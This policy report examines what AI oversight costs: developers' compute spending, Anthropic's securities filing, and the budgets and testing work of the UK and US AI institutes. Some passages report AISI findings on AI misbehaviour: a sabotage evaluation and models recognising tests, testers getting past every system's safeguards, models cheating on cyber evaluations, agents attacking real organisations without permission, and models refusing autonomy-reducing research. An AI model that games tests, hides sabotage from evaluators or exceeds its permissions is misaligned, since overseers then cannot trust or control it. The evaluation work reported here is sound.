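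Replication is expensive partly because of the price of chips and partly because developers keep their methods secret. On these figures, an agency that had OpenAI's methods could have repeated the company's final runs of 2024 for about half a billion dollars, while the research behind them cost ten times that. For MiniMax, the ratio is between four and five. These ratios are upper limits on the extra cost to an agency without the methods, since some of the knowledge is public and the agency would not have to repeat every failed experiment.

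If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, $5.6 million of final training would imply roughly $25 million to $58 million of research compute. This is only an illustration, because the shares cover everything a company released in a year rather than a single model.

### The whole computing bill

The largest developers now spend far more on computing in total than any estimate for a training run. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is about $107 million a day, more than ten times the US center's yearly appropriation of $10 million.

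Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which became public through the journalist Ed Zitron rather than a regulator, give this figure some support. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts total costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. The close match may be partly coincidental, because OpenAI also rents computing from other suppliers and may pay Microsoft for other things.

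Anthropic's and OpenAI's bills are growing about as fast as the cost of the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth at a factor of four a year for Anthropic and three for OpenAI, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the most expensive runs. It is therefore unclear whether the final training run's share of each bill is shrinking.

The balance between research and inference varies a good deal from one company to another. Epoch AI's breakdown compares three of them:

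| Share of total expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | Not separated | 15% | 23% |
| Other | 30%, including staff | 27% | 15% |

The two Chinese companies had little revenue, and so few customers to serve. Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue, and inference took a much larger share of its spending. The Chinese percentages come from prospectuses, with page numbers anyone can look up. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative" because they rest on second-hand reports of projections the company made in December 2025. The inference figure is deduced from a reported gross margin of 40%, which means that serving customers took 60 cents of each dollar of revenue.

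### What Anthropic's filing separates and what it lumps together

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which became public on 26 October 2026, is a better source. A company must file this statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, before it can sell shares to the American public. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter accounts. By 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $60 billion worth, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

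Anthropic's accounts list "compute and infrastructure" separately from charges unrelated to running the business. The company's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that $72.4 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the same six months, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, and the operating loss was $693 million.

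Anthropic's computing costs came to $9.863 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that total operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion, so computing made up 56% of them. The computing figure includes training and experiments as well as inference (answering customers' requests), so it cannot be used to calculate a gross margin, as Sacra points out.

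| Subject | What Anthropic reports | What the figure combines |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $9.863 billion in the third quarter | Training, experiments and inference |
| Short-term compute | $5.0 billion in the third quarter | All uses of the rented chips |
| Cloud partners | More than 40% of revenue, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft | The three partners |
| Future commitments | About $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure | Research and service to customers, over two decades |
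| Revenue | $26.3 billion from usage and $6.9 billion from subscriptions, January to September | All models |

The filing can be used to check the press reports about 2025. Compute and infrastructure cost $4.4 billion in the first nine months of that year. Revenue in the last quarter was about $2.0 billion, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company was then taking in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. That implies about $3 billion in computing costs for the quarter and about $7.4 billion for the year, compared with $6.8 billion in Epoch AI's breakdown. The reported total was roughly right, but this check cannot confirm how much of it went to training.

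The 2025 split does not hold for 2026 either. If serving customers still cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue, the total for the third quarter of 2026 would have been $10.2 billion, more than the whole computing line. The cost per dollar of revenue must have fallen, but the line does not show by how much. At 40 cents per dollar, about $3 billion would be left for research, and at 20 cents about $6.5 billion. An outsider's estimate of what Anthropic spends on developing models could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

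The largest figure in the filing, $895.4 billion, is easy to misuse because it covers purchases and leases that Anthropic has agreed to make over a period running to 2045. About half of it falls after 2030. Only $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, though even that is almost twice the third quarter's rate of spending. These commitments are not yet costs, but many of them are binding. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion in the October version and reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount, whether or not it uses the capacity.

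Anthropic also plans to buy more of its own chips instead of renting them. A company records rent as it uses the chips but spreads the price of its own hardware over several years, much as the amortised method does. Anthropic's computing expense in a given quarter will then be a less reliable measure of the cash it spent that quarter.

Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, object that Anthropic gives too little detail about its cloud partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own customers and also sell computing to Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't publish what it pays each partner or how much revenue each brings in, and at the beginning of November it had not yet filed its computing contracts. It did disclose its commitment to Google's cloud, which the November amendment put at about $121.3 billion, according to Rijo (2026)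 in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to use its power to request more information, partly because other AI companies will use Anthropic's filing as a model.

### Why an investor's figures are of limited use to an auditor

Under American securities law, a company that offers shares to the public must publish accounts audited by an independent accounting firm, explain its results, describe its main risks and file its important contracts. Once listed, it must report every quarter. Investors can sue over a false statement or a misleading omission if the fact was material, meaning a reasonable investor would have thought it important.

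The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained each model, including how much compute they used, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Neither law requires developers to publish what they spend on computing. Nobody could make Anthropic publish this until it decided to sell shares to the public, and developers that stay private can still keep these figures to themselves.

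Securities law sometimes also leads companies to disclose facts that matter to a safety auditor, if those facts threaten the business. Rijo reports that in the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". On 10 November it amended the filing again to say it had met this definition, based on what it expected from future models.

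Materiality also explains why so much is missing from the accounts. A few tens of millions of dollars for one training run hardly matters to the value of a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue, even if the model is dangerous. Accountants therefore add up spending by quarter and by type of expense. An AI auditor needs to know a particular model's training data, the order of its training stages, the rewards used, the failed attempts and the results of internal tests. No accounting rule requires a company to publish any of this.

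The totals don't even show how many large models a company has trained. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter was enough to pay for twenty training runs at the estimated cost of Grok 4, but it is equally consistent with one such run or none. A developer could therefore hide a run of that size, about 5% of the quarter's bill, within the published total.

Dollars are also a poor measure of computing when prices vary. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term contracts. The ratio of revenue to computing expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Computing expense rose partly because Anthropic bought more computing and partly because it paid higher prices. Outsiders cannot separate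 the two effects without seeing the contracts, so they cannot convert the expense into FLOP precisely.

Some of the figures are more reliable than others. Strauss and O'Reilly describe the filing as largely audited, but the third-quarter accounts were unaudited when Anthropic published them. The SEC does not vouch for the contents of a prospectus, and the standard warning on the cover says that claiming otherwise is a crime. SEC staff can ask questions, but these concern what investors need to know.

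The accounts give an auditor an upper limit on how much computing a company used, since it cannot have used more than it obtained. They also help an auditor identify which records to request. Anthropic needs invoices from its suppliers to produce its single line for compute and infrastructure, and the teams that run its chips presumably log which jobs used them. Together, those records could show when a large run took place and roughly how much compute it used. But they are internal to the company, and a securities filing gives an AI auditor no right to see them.

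## The UK AI Security Institute and the rising price of a good test

A few years ago, the inference needed to test a finished model cost little, but the price has risen quickly now that models can work on a single task for hours. AISI, the best-funded national evaluator, has measured what testers miss when they spend less.

### Money, staff and a supercomputer

Britain set up AISI in 2023 as part of its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's (2025) spending plans gave AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, which DSIT described as enough to "maintain current operations". That is about $80 million a year, eight times the US center's appropriation. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This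 would raise the yearly budget to £100 million if spread over three years, or triple it if spent in one.

AISI counted more than 30 researchers on its technical team in May 2024. DSIT (2026) reported in its annual accounts that AISI had over 100 technical staff by the summer of 2026. At the $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues assumed for developers' employees, a hundred people would cost $33 million, or about two fifths of AISI's usual budget. AISI presumably pays much less, which makes recruiting harder. Alongside its own testing, it also funds research, listing more than £15 million in grants.

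In July 2026 a new government moved AISI into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported. The move brought the institute closer to the centre of government but did not by itself give it any power over developers.

AISI can also draw on public computing. When the government founded the institute, it promised AISI priority access to the country's new AI supercomputers. The largest of these, Isambard-AI, opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. At 35% utilisation, the whole machine would take about four months to repeat GPT-4's final training run. It would need more than five years to supply the chip-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

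Isambard-AI is also of little use for testing the leading closed models. Their developers keep the weights, so when AISI tests Claude or GPT, the model runs on chips that the developer or its cloud partners control. A public supercomputer is useful for running open-weight models, studying a network's internals and training small models. In 2026, for example, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It also studied whether filtering the training data of open-weight protein models makes them safer. AISI does not appear to have published how much of this work it does on Isambard-AI.

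### Testing by agreement

AISI tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers, since no British law requires developers to submit them. DSIT reports that AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as voluntary. It expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and started one with Microsoft in May 2026. A minister told Parliament in June 2026 that developers respect AISI and "that is why it has early access", according to a transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. That may well be true, but because the access is voluntary, a developer could end it after an unwelcome result.

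By late 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, covers hacking, chemistry and biology, the ability to act without supervision, developers' safeguards, and effects on society. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. AISI's testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, though this had become harder for some kinds of request. One model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier.

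Much of this work used little computing power by a developer's standards. To score models on biology, AISI first needed people with doctorates to answer the same questions, and it had laboratory workers try some of the procedures that models wrote. Other studies recruited members of the public and measured how a model affected them. For its automatic tests, AISI normally had each model attempt each task ten times, because a model can fail a task once and succeed the next time. It acknowledged that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

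In March 2026, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in answer to a written question that AISI had found many vulnerabilities in developers' models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the following months, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with the US center.

### A test of sabotage

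*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) shows what an evaluation needs besides computing power. AISI tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released.

A second model ran each test. It played the user, invented the results of any tools the tested model called, and could rewind the conversation to try another approach. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the model was helping to change or replace itself, and whether it worked alone. They built the setting to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after studying the requests it sends to Anthropic's servers.

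The institute found no confirmed sabotage. An automatic grader flagged some transcripts, but staff read a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, particularly with research that would reduce a model's autonomy.

Because models can sometimes recognise a test, the researchers also measured how realistic their setting was. They asked models to tell simulated coding sessions from real ones by AISI staff. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were less convincing. With its reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of them without prompting, and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%.

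Souly and colleagues describe the result as initial evidence, since a model that sabotages research only when it is sure it won't be caught would pass the test. More computing power would not have fixed this weakness. The researchers relied on Anthropic for early access to Opus 4.5, and they saw the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5. They also needed people who could design a believable scenario and read the transcripts.

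### Capability as a curve over computing

For other tests, the amount of computing matters a great deal. In many evaluations, an AI agent, a model that can use tools and take many steps by itself, works on a task until it succeeds or reaches a limit. AISI explained in March 2026, when it reported early results with the security company Irregular, that these limits keep tests affordable and comparable. Until recently they rarely changed the result, because models lost track of long tasks and gained little from a higher limit.

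A much larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), later tested three versions of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models attempted each task in five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, ten times. In only five of those attempts were they told whether each answer was correct. They could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and when the record of their work grew too long, they replaced the older parts with a summary. The study also used earlier results from two hacking benchmarks, which raised the number of models from six to twelve.

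| Benchmark | Tasks | Token budget per attempt | Effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | 86 | 10 million | +1.3 points over the usual 7.3 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 30 million | +0.3 points over the usual 16 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 10 million | +11.7 points over the usual 1 million |
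| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 5 million | +11.9 points over the usual 64,000 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 10 million | +0.3 points over the usual 16,000 |
| Capture the flag (short hacking puzzles) | 71 | 50 million | All ten models still improving at the limit |
| The Last Ones (a simulated attack on a network) | 1, in 32 steps | 100 million | Three of five models still improving at the limit |

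The gains differ widely by task. More computing seems to help most when a model can check its work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. On the medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The averages for mathematics and expert questions are imprecise because their spread is almost as large as the averages themselves, and FrontierMath had only twelve tasks.

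The table shows almost no gain on software tasks, while AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post about the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. The results differ because the table's comparison starts at 7 or 16 million tokens, which some testers already allow. By then models have made most of the gain, which a tester who stops at 1 million would miss.

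The scoring was also generous. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, even when the model could not identify which one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. This matters less for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. On the other hand, the researchers used one simple set of tools for all the models, and a specialist might get better results from the models.

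The July post concludes that a model's capability is a curve plotted against the amount of computing used, rather than a single score. If the curve is still rising when the tester stops, the score is only a lower limit. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

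For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt with the time a skilled person would need. The tokens required grew roughly in proportion to human time, or somewhat more slowly. As a rule of thumb, AISI says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures rise faster than its own results imply. If an hour's work takes 1.5 million tokens, which fits The Last Ones, a forty-hour week should take about 60 million. The link between task length and token use is fairly convincing, but the rule of thumb is too unreliable for planning a budget.

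### Faster progress at larger budgets

A token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI measures hacking ability by an 80% time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The best models in mid-2026 had a horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about fourteen hours with 50 million.

Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the trend over time is steeper when the token budget is larger. For models released in the previous year, it was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one, according to The Decoder's report on the study. Over a year, it would grow by a factor of 160 to 560 at the larger budget and 16 to 44 at the smaller. Such growth may not last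 that long, but a government that plans from tests at the smaller budget would expect far less change.

AISI's earlier estimate, a doubling every 4.7 months, also used 2.5 million tokens. That doubling time is longer than 67 to 91 days because the estimate goes back to late 2024, and progress has sped up since then.

The longer horizons are less certain than the shorter ones. AISI had explained earlier that it kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens, even though this understates what models can do, because without a limit models succeeded at too many tasks for it to calculate a horizon. Its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, so an estimate of fourteen hours rests on very few tasks. The evidence supports the direction of the effect well, but not the exact doubling time.

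Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. AISI mentions this in a footnote and describes the work behind it as forthcoming, so the reasons are unclear. An evaluator cannot assume that a new model can do everything the previous one could, and a small sample of tasks might happen to include many on which the new model is worse. Both problems are reasons to rerun the whole suite for each release, which costs more.

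An evaluator with little money would therefore tend to underestimate risk, most of all for the newest models. It would cut off the longest tasks first, including the multi-step attacks that worry governments most. A criminal group or hostile state focused on one target can spend far more on a single attack than a tester spends on one of a thousand attempts. At $5 per million tokens, the 30 million tokens that The Last Ones requires would cost $150, which almost any attacker could afford.

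### What a thorough test costs

The computing cost of an evaluation is simple to calculate:

Cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Suppose an agency has a model attempt 100 tasks ten times each, at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens. If every attempt uses its full budget, the costs are:

| Token budget per attempt | Total tokens | Cost per attempt | Total cost |
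|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2.5 billion | $12.50 | $12,500 |
| 50 million | 50 billion | $250 | $250,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | $5,000 | $5 million |

The last row is now realistic, since AISI mentions a model that used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild an existing program from scratch, a job that would have taken an engineer weeks. Still, $250,000 is about 0.05% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4, and even $5 million is only about 1%.

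A single price per token is a simplification. Developers charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads, and much less for text it has already read that the system has stored, or cached. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so most of its tokens may be cached. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of what agents can build on a fixed budget, counts written tokens as twice the cost of newly read ones and cached tokens as a tenth.

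Actual prices vary enormously. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article from April, gives $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written for Claude Opus 4.1, against $0.10 and $0.40 for Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are now old, but they show the range. If 90% of an agent's tokens are cached and charged at a tenth of the reading price, 8% are newly read and 2% are written, the average is about $4 per million for Opus 4.1 and 2.5 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 50 billion tokens in the example would then cost about $200,000 with Opus 4.1, or $810,000 without caching, and $1,250 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. So $5 per million tokens is a reasonable price for an expensive model with caching, but far too high for a cheap one.

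But few attempts use the whole budget. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, the full budgets for the five main benchmarks would have allowed about 329 billion tokens, or $1.6 million at $5 per million. Most attempts ended early because the model had solved the task or was repeating itself. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where more than 8% of attempts ran out of tokens. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a second-hand summary of research on hacking tests, puts the average cost of an attempt with a budget of 50 million tokens at about $10 and the highest at $60. If that is right, the thousand attempts in the example would cost about $10,000 rather than $250,000. The summary is not a reliable source, but early stopping and caching could plausibly explain such a difference.

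Published costs of other evaluations mostly fall below the example. Hugging Face collected the following:

| Evaluation | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | One agent answering questions that require tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One attempt at each of 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | About $40,000 |
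| The same leaderboard with eight repeats | A more reliable version | About $320,000 |

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that compares agents under common conditions, ran 21,730 attempts for its $40,000, or less than $2 each. The example's $250 per attempt is more than a hundred times as much because it assumes very long attempts at a high price. PaperBench, whose tasks take many hours, costs about $475 per paper. Long tasks can therefore cost hundreds of dollars per attempt in practice, though most published evaluations are much cheaper.

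Spending more does not guarantee a better result. On a benchmark of web tasks, one agent cost $1,577 and succeeded 40% of the time, while another cost $171 and succeeded 42%. The leaderboard's researchers found that asking models to reason harder lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. An evaluator has to find out where extra tokens help, which takes some skill.

### What brings the bill down

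Testers can save a lot by stopping once they know enough. In 2026 AISI released optstop, a free tool that determines during an evaluation whether more attempts are worth making. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains the method. After each batch of results, the program calculates a range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It does this for repeated attempts at one task and for groups of tasks, and uses the results from each task to improve its estimates for the others. The evaluation stops when the range is narrow enough or is no longer changing. Otherwise, it runs to its planned end.

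*Knowing When to Stop* reports that in tests with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each, optstop removed between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts with almost no effect on the scores. Savings on that scale would cut the $250,000 example to between $7,500 and $107,500. The savings would probably be smaller in tests for dangerous abilities. AISI tested the tool on public benchmarks with short tasks, such as mathematics problems and writing exercises. In a test for a dangerous ability, a single success in a hundred attempts may be the most important result, so optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, and saves less. The attempts it removes may also be the cheaper ones, since failed attempts tend to run longest.

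Another approach is to use fewer tasks. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) describes an adaptive test for programming agents, which picks each task according to how the agent did on the earlier ones. With 25 tasks, it predicted an agent's success rate on all 500 with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. Counting successes on 25 random tasks gave an error of 7.0 points. A full run costs hundreds of dollars, so the saving is considerable. The method relies on knowing how hard each task is, so it works only if many other agents have already attempted the tasks. Nobody has that information for a new and secret test of hacking or biology. AISI gives this as a reason for building optstop, which works without that information.

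AISI is also trying to use cheap runs to predict how a model would perform with a large budget. If this works, an agency could save its most expensive attempts for tasks where the prediction is uncertain.

Free or discounted access would reduce the bill further. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million of model credits to a new British biosecurity initiative, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The offer, which does not include AISI, is more than three times AISI's usual yearly budget. Providing the credits would presumably cost the companies much less than £200 million, since credits are worth their retail price only to the customer.

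Credits would make a public body more dependent on the companies it examines. A developer can let credits expire, limit them to certain models or reduce them after a dispute. An agency that relies on free tokens may then have to run smaller tests, which AISI's results show make a model look less capable. The agency could protect itself by keeping enough money to pay full price for its most important tests. AISI does not appear to publish what it pays developers for tokens, so outsiders cannot tell how vulnerable it is to such changes.

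Falling token prices help attackers as well as AISI. If tokens become ten times cheaper, AISI can afford a test ten times as long, but it also needs one, because criminals can afford attacks ten times as long. Tasks are getting longer as well. If the tokens a task needs grow roughly in line with its length, each doubling of the time horizon makes a test at the frontier 1.6 to 2 times as expensive at constant token prices. With a doubling every two or three months, token prices would have to fall extremely fast to keep the cost of a test constant. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved some tasks with fewer tokens than older ones, but only on four of six benchmarks.

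### Whether computing, staff or access limits AISI most

Hugging Face's article argues that AI safety institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits. This is believable for a small institute or a university but doubtful for AISI, which tested about 15 systems a year in its first two years. Running five suites the size of the example on each system, at 50 million tokens per attempt and with no discounts or early stopping, would cost about $19 million a year. That is a serious expense, nearly a quarter of AISI's usual budget, but actual costs are probably several times lower, and the budget is growing. AISI could not routinely afford a billion tokens per attempt, but it could for a few tasks.

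A shortage of skilled people limits AISI more directly. It had only six hacking tasks of eight hours or more because such tasks are hard to write and someone must work out how long an expert would take to do them. In July 2026 it reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score means little until someone has studied how the model achieved it. The tests also need a secure setting. AISI's requirements for large-scale testing include places to run untrusted code, computers to host models and a system for auditing calls to developers.

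AISI learned in 2026 how hard such a setting is to build, when AI agents in a routine hacking test took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI disclosed the incident, changed its security arrangements and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through the software supply chain. More tokens would have given the agents more time to do damage. Preventing such incidents takes engineers, and AISI has to compete for them with the companies it tests.

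Access is probably an even tighter limit, at least for closed models. AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5 before its release. More money allows many attempts to run at once, but it does little to speed up one long attempt, because each step depends on the one before. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain less from being restarted many times and more from working without a break, so as models improve, a short testing period may miss more of what they can do. The extra £120 million does not give AISI more days with an unreleased model, the written reasoning of GPT-5 or the right to test a model that its developer does not want to share.

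For open-weight models, however, AISI's main constraint is staff, followed by computing power, because it can download the models, run them on its own chips for as long as it likes and inspect their internals without asking anyone.

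## The US center and its $10 million appropriation

The US center does roughly the same job as AISI with a fraction of the money, and most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the US. The US is therefore the place where a shortage of public money is most likely to explain weak oversight.

### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the center in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and technical standards laboratory. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said then that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). On 29 September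 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era of "super intelligence". The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The center still does much of the same work under its new name. Its staff test unreleased American models by agreement with the developers, test foreign models that anyone can download, and write guidance on testing. Since 2025 they have focused more on national security and Chinese models. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended many more tasks for the center but provided no money for them. In May 2026 the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).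 It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the center gets and what others want it to get

Congress gave the center $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 wording was "up to" $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), so the center could receive less. The center also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has published a detailed estimate of the center's needs, spreads the loan evenly over 2025 and 2026, which brings the center's 2026 funding to $15 million.

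The loan explains why sources give two different figures for the gap with Britain. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the center gets about one eighth of AISI's budget. That ratio compares the $10 million appropriation with AISI's usual £60 million, or about $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has "almost six times" the center's funding. That ratio uses the $15 million that includes the loan and AISI's £66 million for 2025–26, about $88 million, which is 5.9 times as much.

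Both ratios are now out of date. The loan covered only the two fiscal years before fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap package extended the Technology Modernization Fund in September, but that does not mean the center will get a second loan. Without one, it is back to $10 million at most. AISI, meanwhile, has the promise of another £120 million. Spread over three years, that would give it about $133 million a year, thirteen times the center's appropriation.

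For 2027 the president asked Congress for $27 million for the center, a base of $11 million plus $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of progress in the United States and abroad. IFP points out that officials prepared this request before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how well models could carry out large cyberattacks. The House of Representatives' spending bill would cut the center's parent institute, NIST, by $160 million, to around $1 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026).

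Congress had not settled the center's funding by the beginning of December. The stopgap funding law expires on 11 December, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the funding levels for science agencies as still under negotiation. Stopgap laws normally continue spending at the previous year's rate, so the center presumably has to plan for $10 million while it waits to learn whether it will get $27 million, which makes it hard to offer anyone a permanent job.

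A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would write the center into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which is less than the administration requested for 2027, and Congress must still appropriate the money each year. Neither the full House nor the Senate appears to have voted on the bill, which will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January.

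The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, calls $20 million "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year in committee and then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the center needed. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a procedural rule that capped the bill's authorisation at $20 million, the ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Both explanations could be true. The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat both said they wanted a higher figure, and in July Obernolte told Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that the true need was "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed that the center could use more money, mainly because testers can earn much more in the private sector.

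The administration could increase the center's budget without waiting for Congress. According to IFP, NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and the agency's leaders can reallocate roughly 70% of it. Raising the center's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take just under a tenth of that flexible money, though the House's proposed cut would make this harder. Other agencies could also lend the center staff or pay it to run evaluations. IFP also recommends a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including the center's. It would raise money quickly, but it would also let developers help finance the body that tests their models.

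### What $84 million would buy

IFP sorted the center's official tasks into four workstreams, estimated the staff each one needs, and compared the results with AISI and other testing organisations. It estimated that a "limited" center would cost $26 million a year and would run basic evaluations of the most serious risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and look for propaganda and hidden backdoors in foreign models. An "equipped" center would cost $84 million a year and could carry out all the official tasks.

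The table shows the equipped version. IFP gives the costs of the four workstreams, and the other rows are calculated from its total and percentages.

| Item | Yearly cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | $3.5 million | Hiring leading researchers and running joint projects with other research agencies |
| Evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | Designing tests, for example for weapons knowledge and hidden backdoors |
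| Monitoring and testing | $13.7 million | Running the tests on new models and following foreign AI |
| Sharing results | $10.2 million | Work with companies, other agencies and international standards bodies |
| Leadership and support | About $13 million | Management, operations and briefings |
| Overhead | About $6.5 million | 10% on top of staff costs |
| Contracts and grants | About $7.1 million | 10% of staff costs plus overhead |
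| Compute | About $5.7 million | 8% of staff costs plus overhead |

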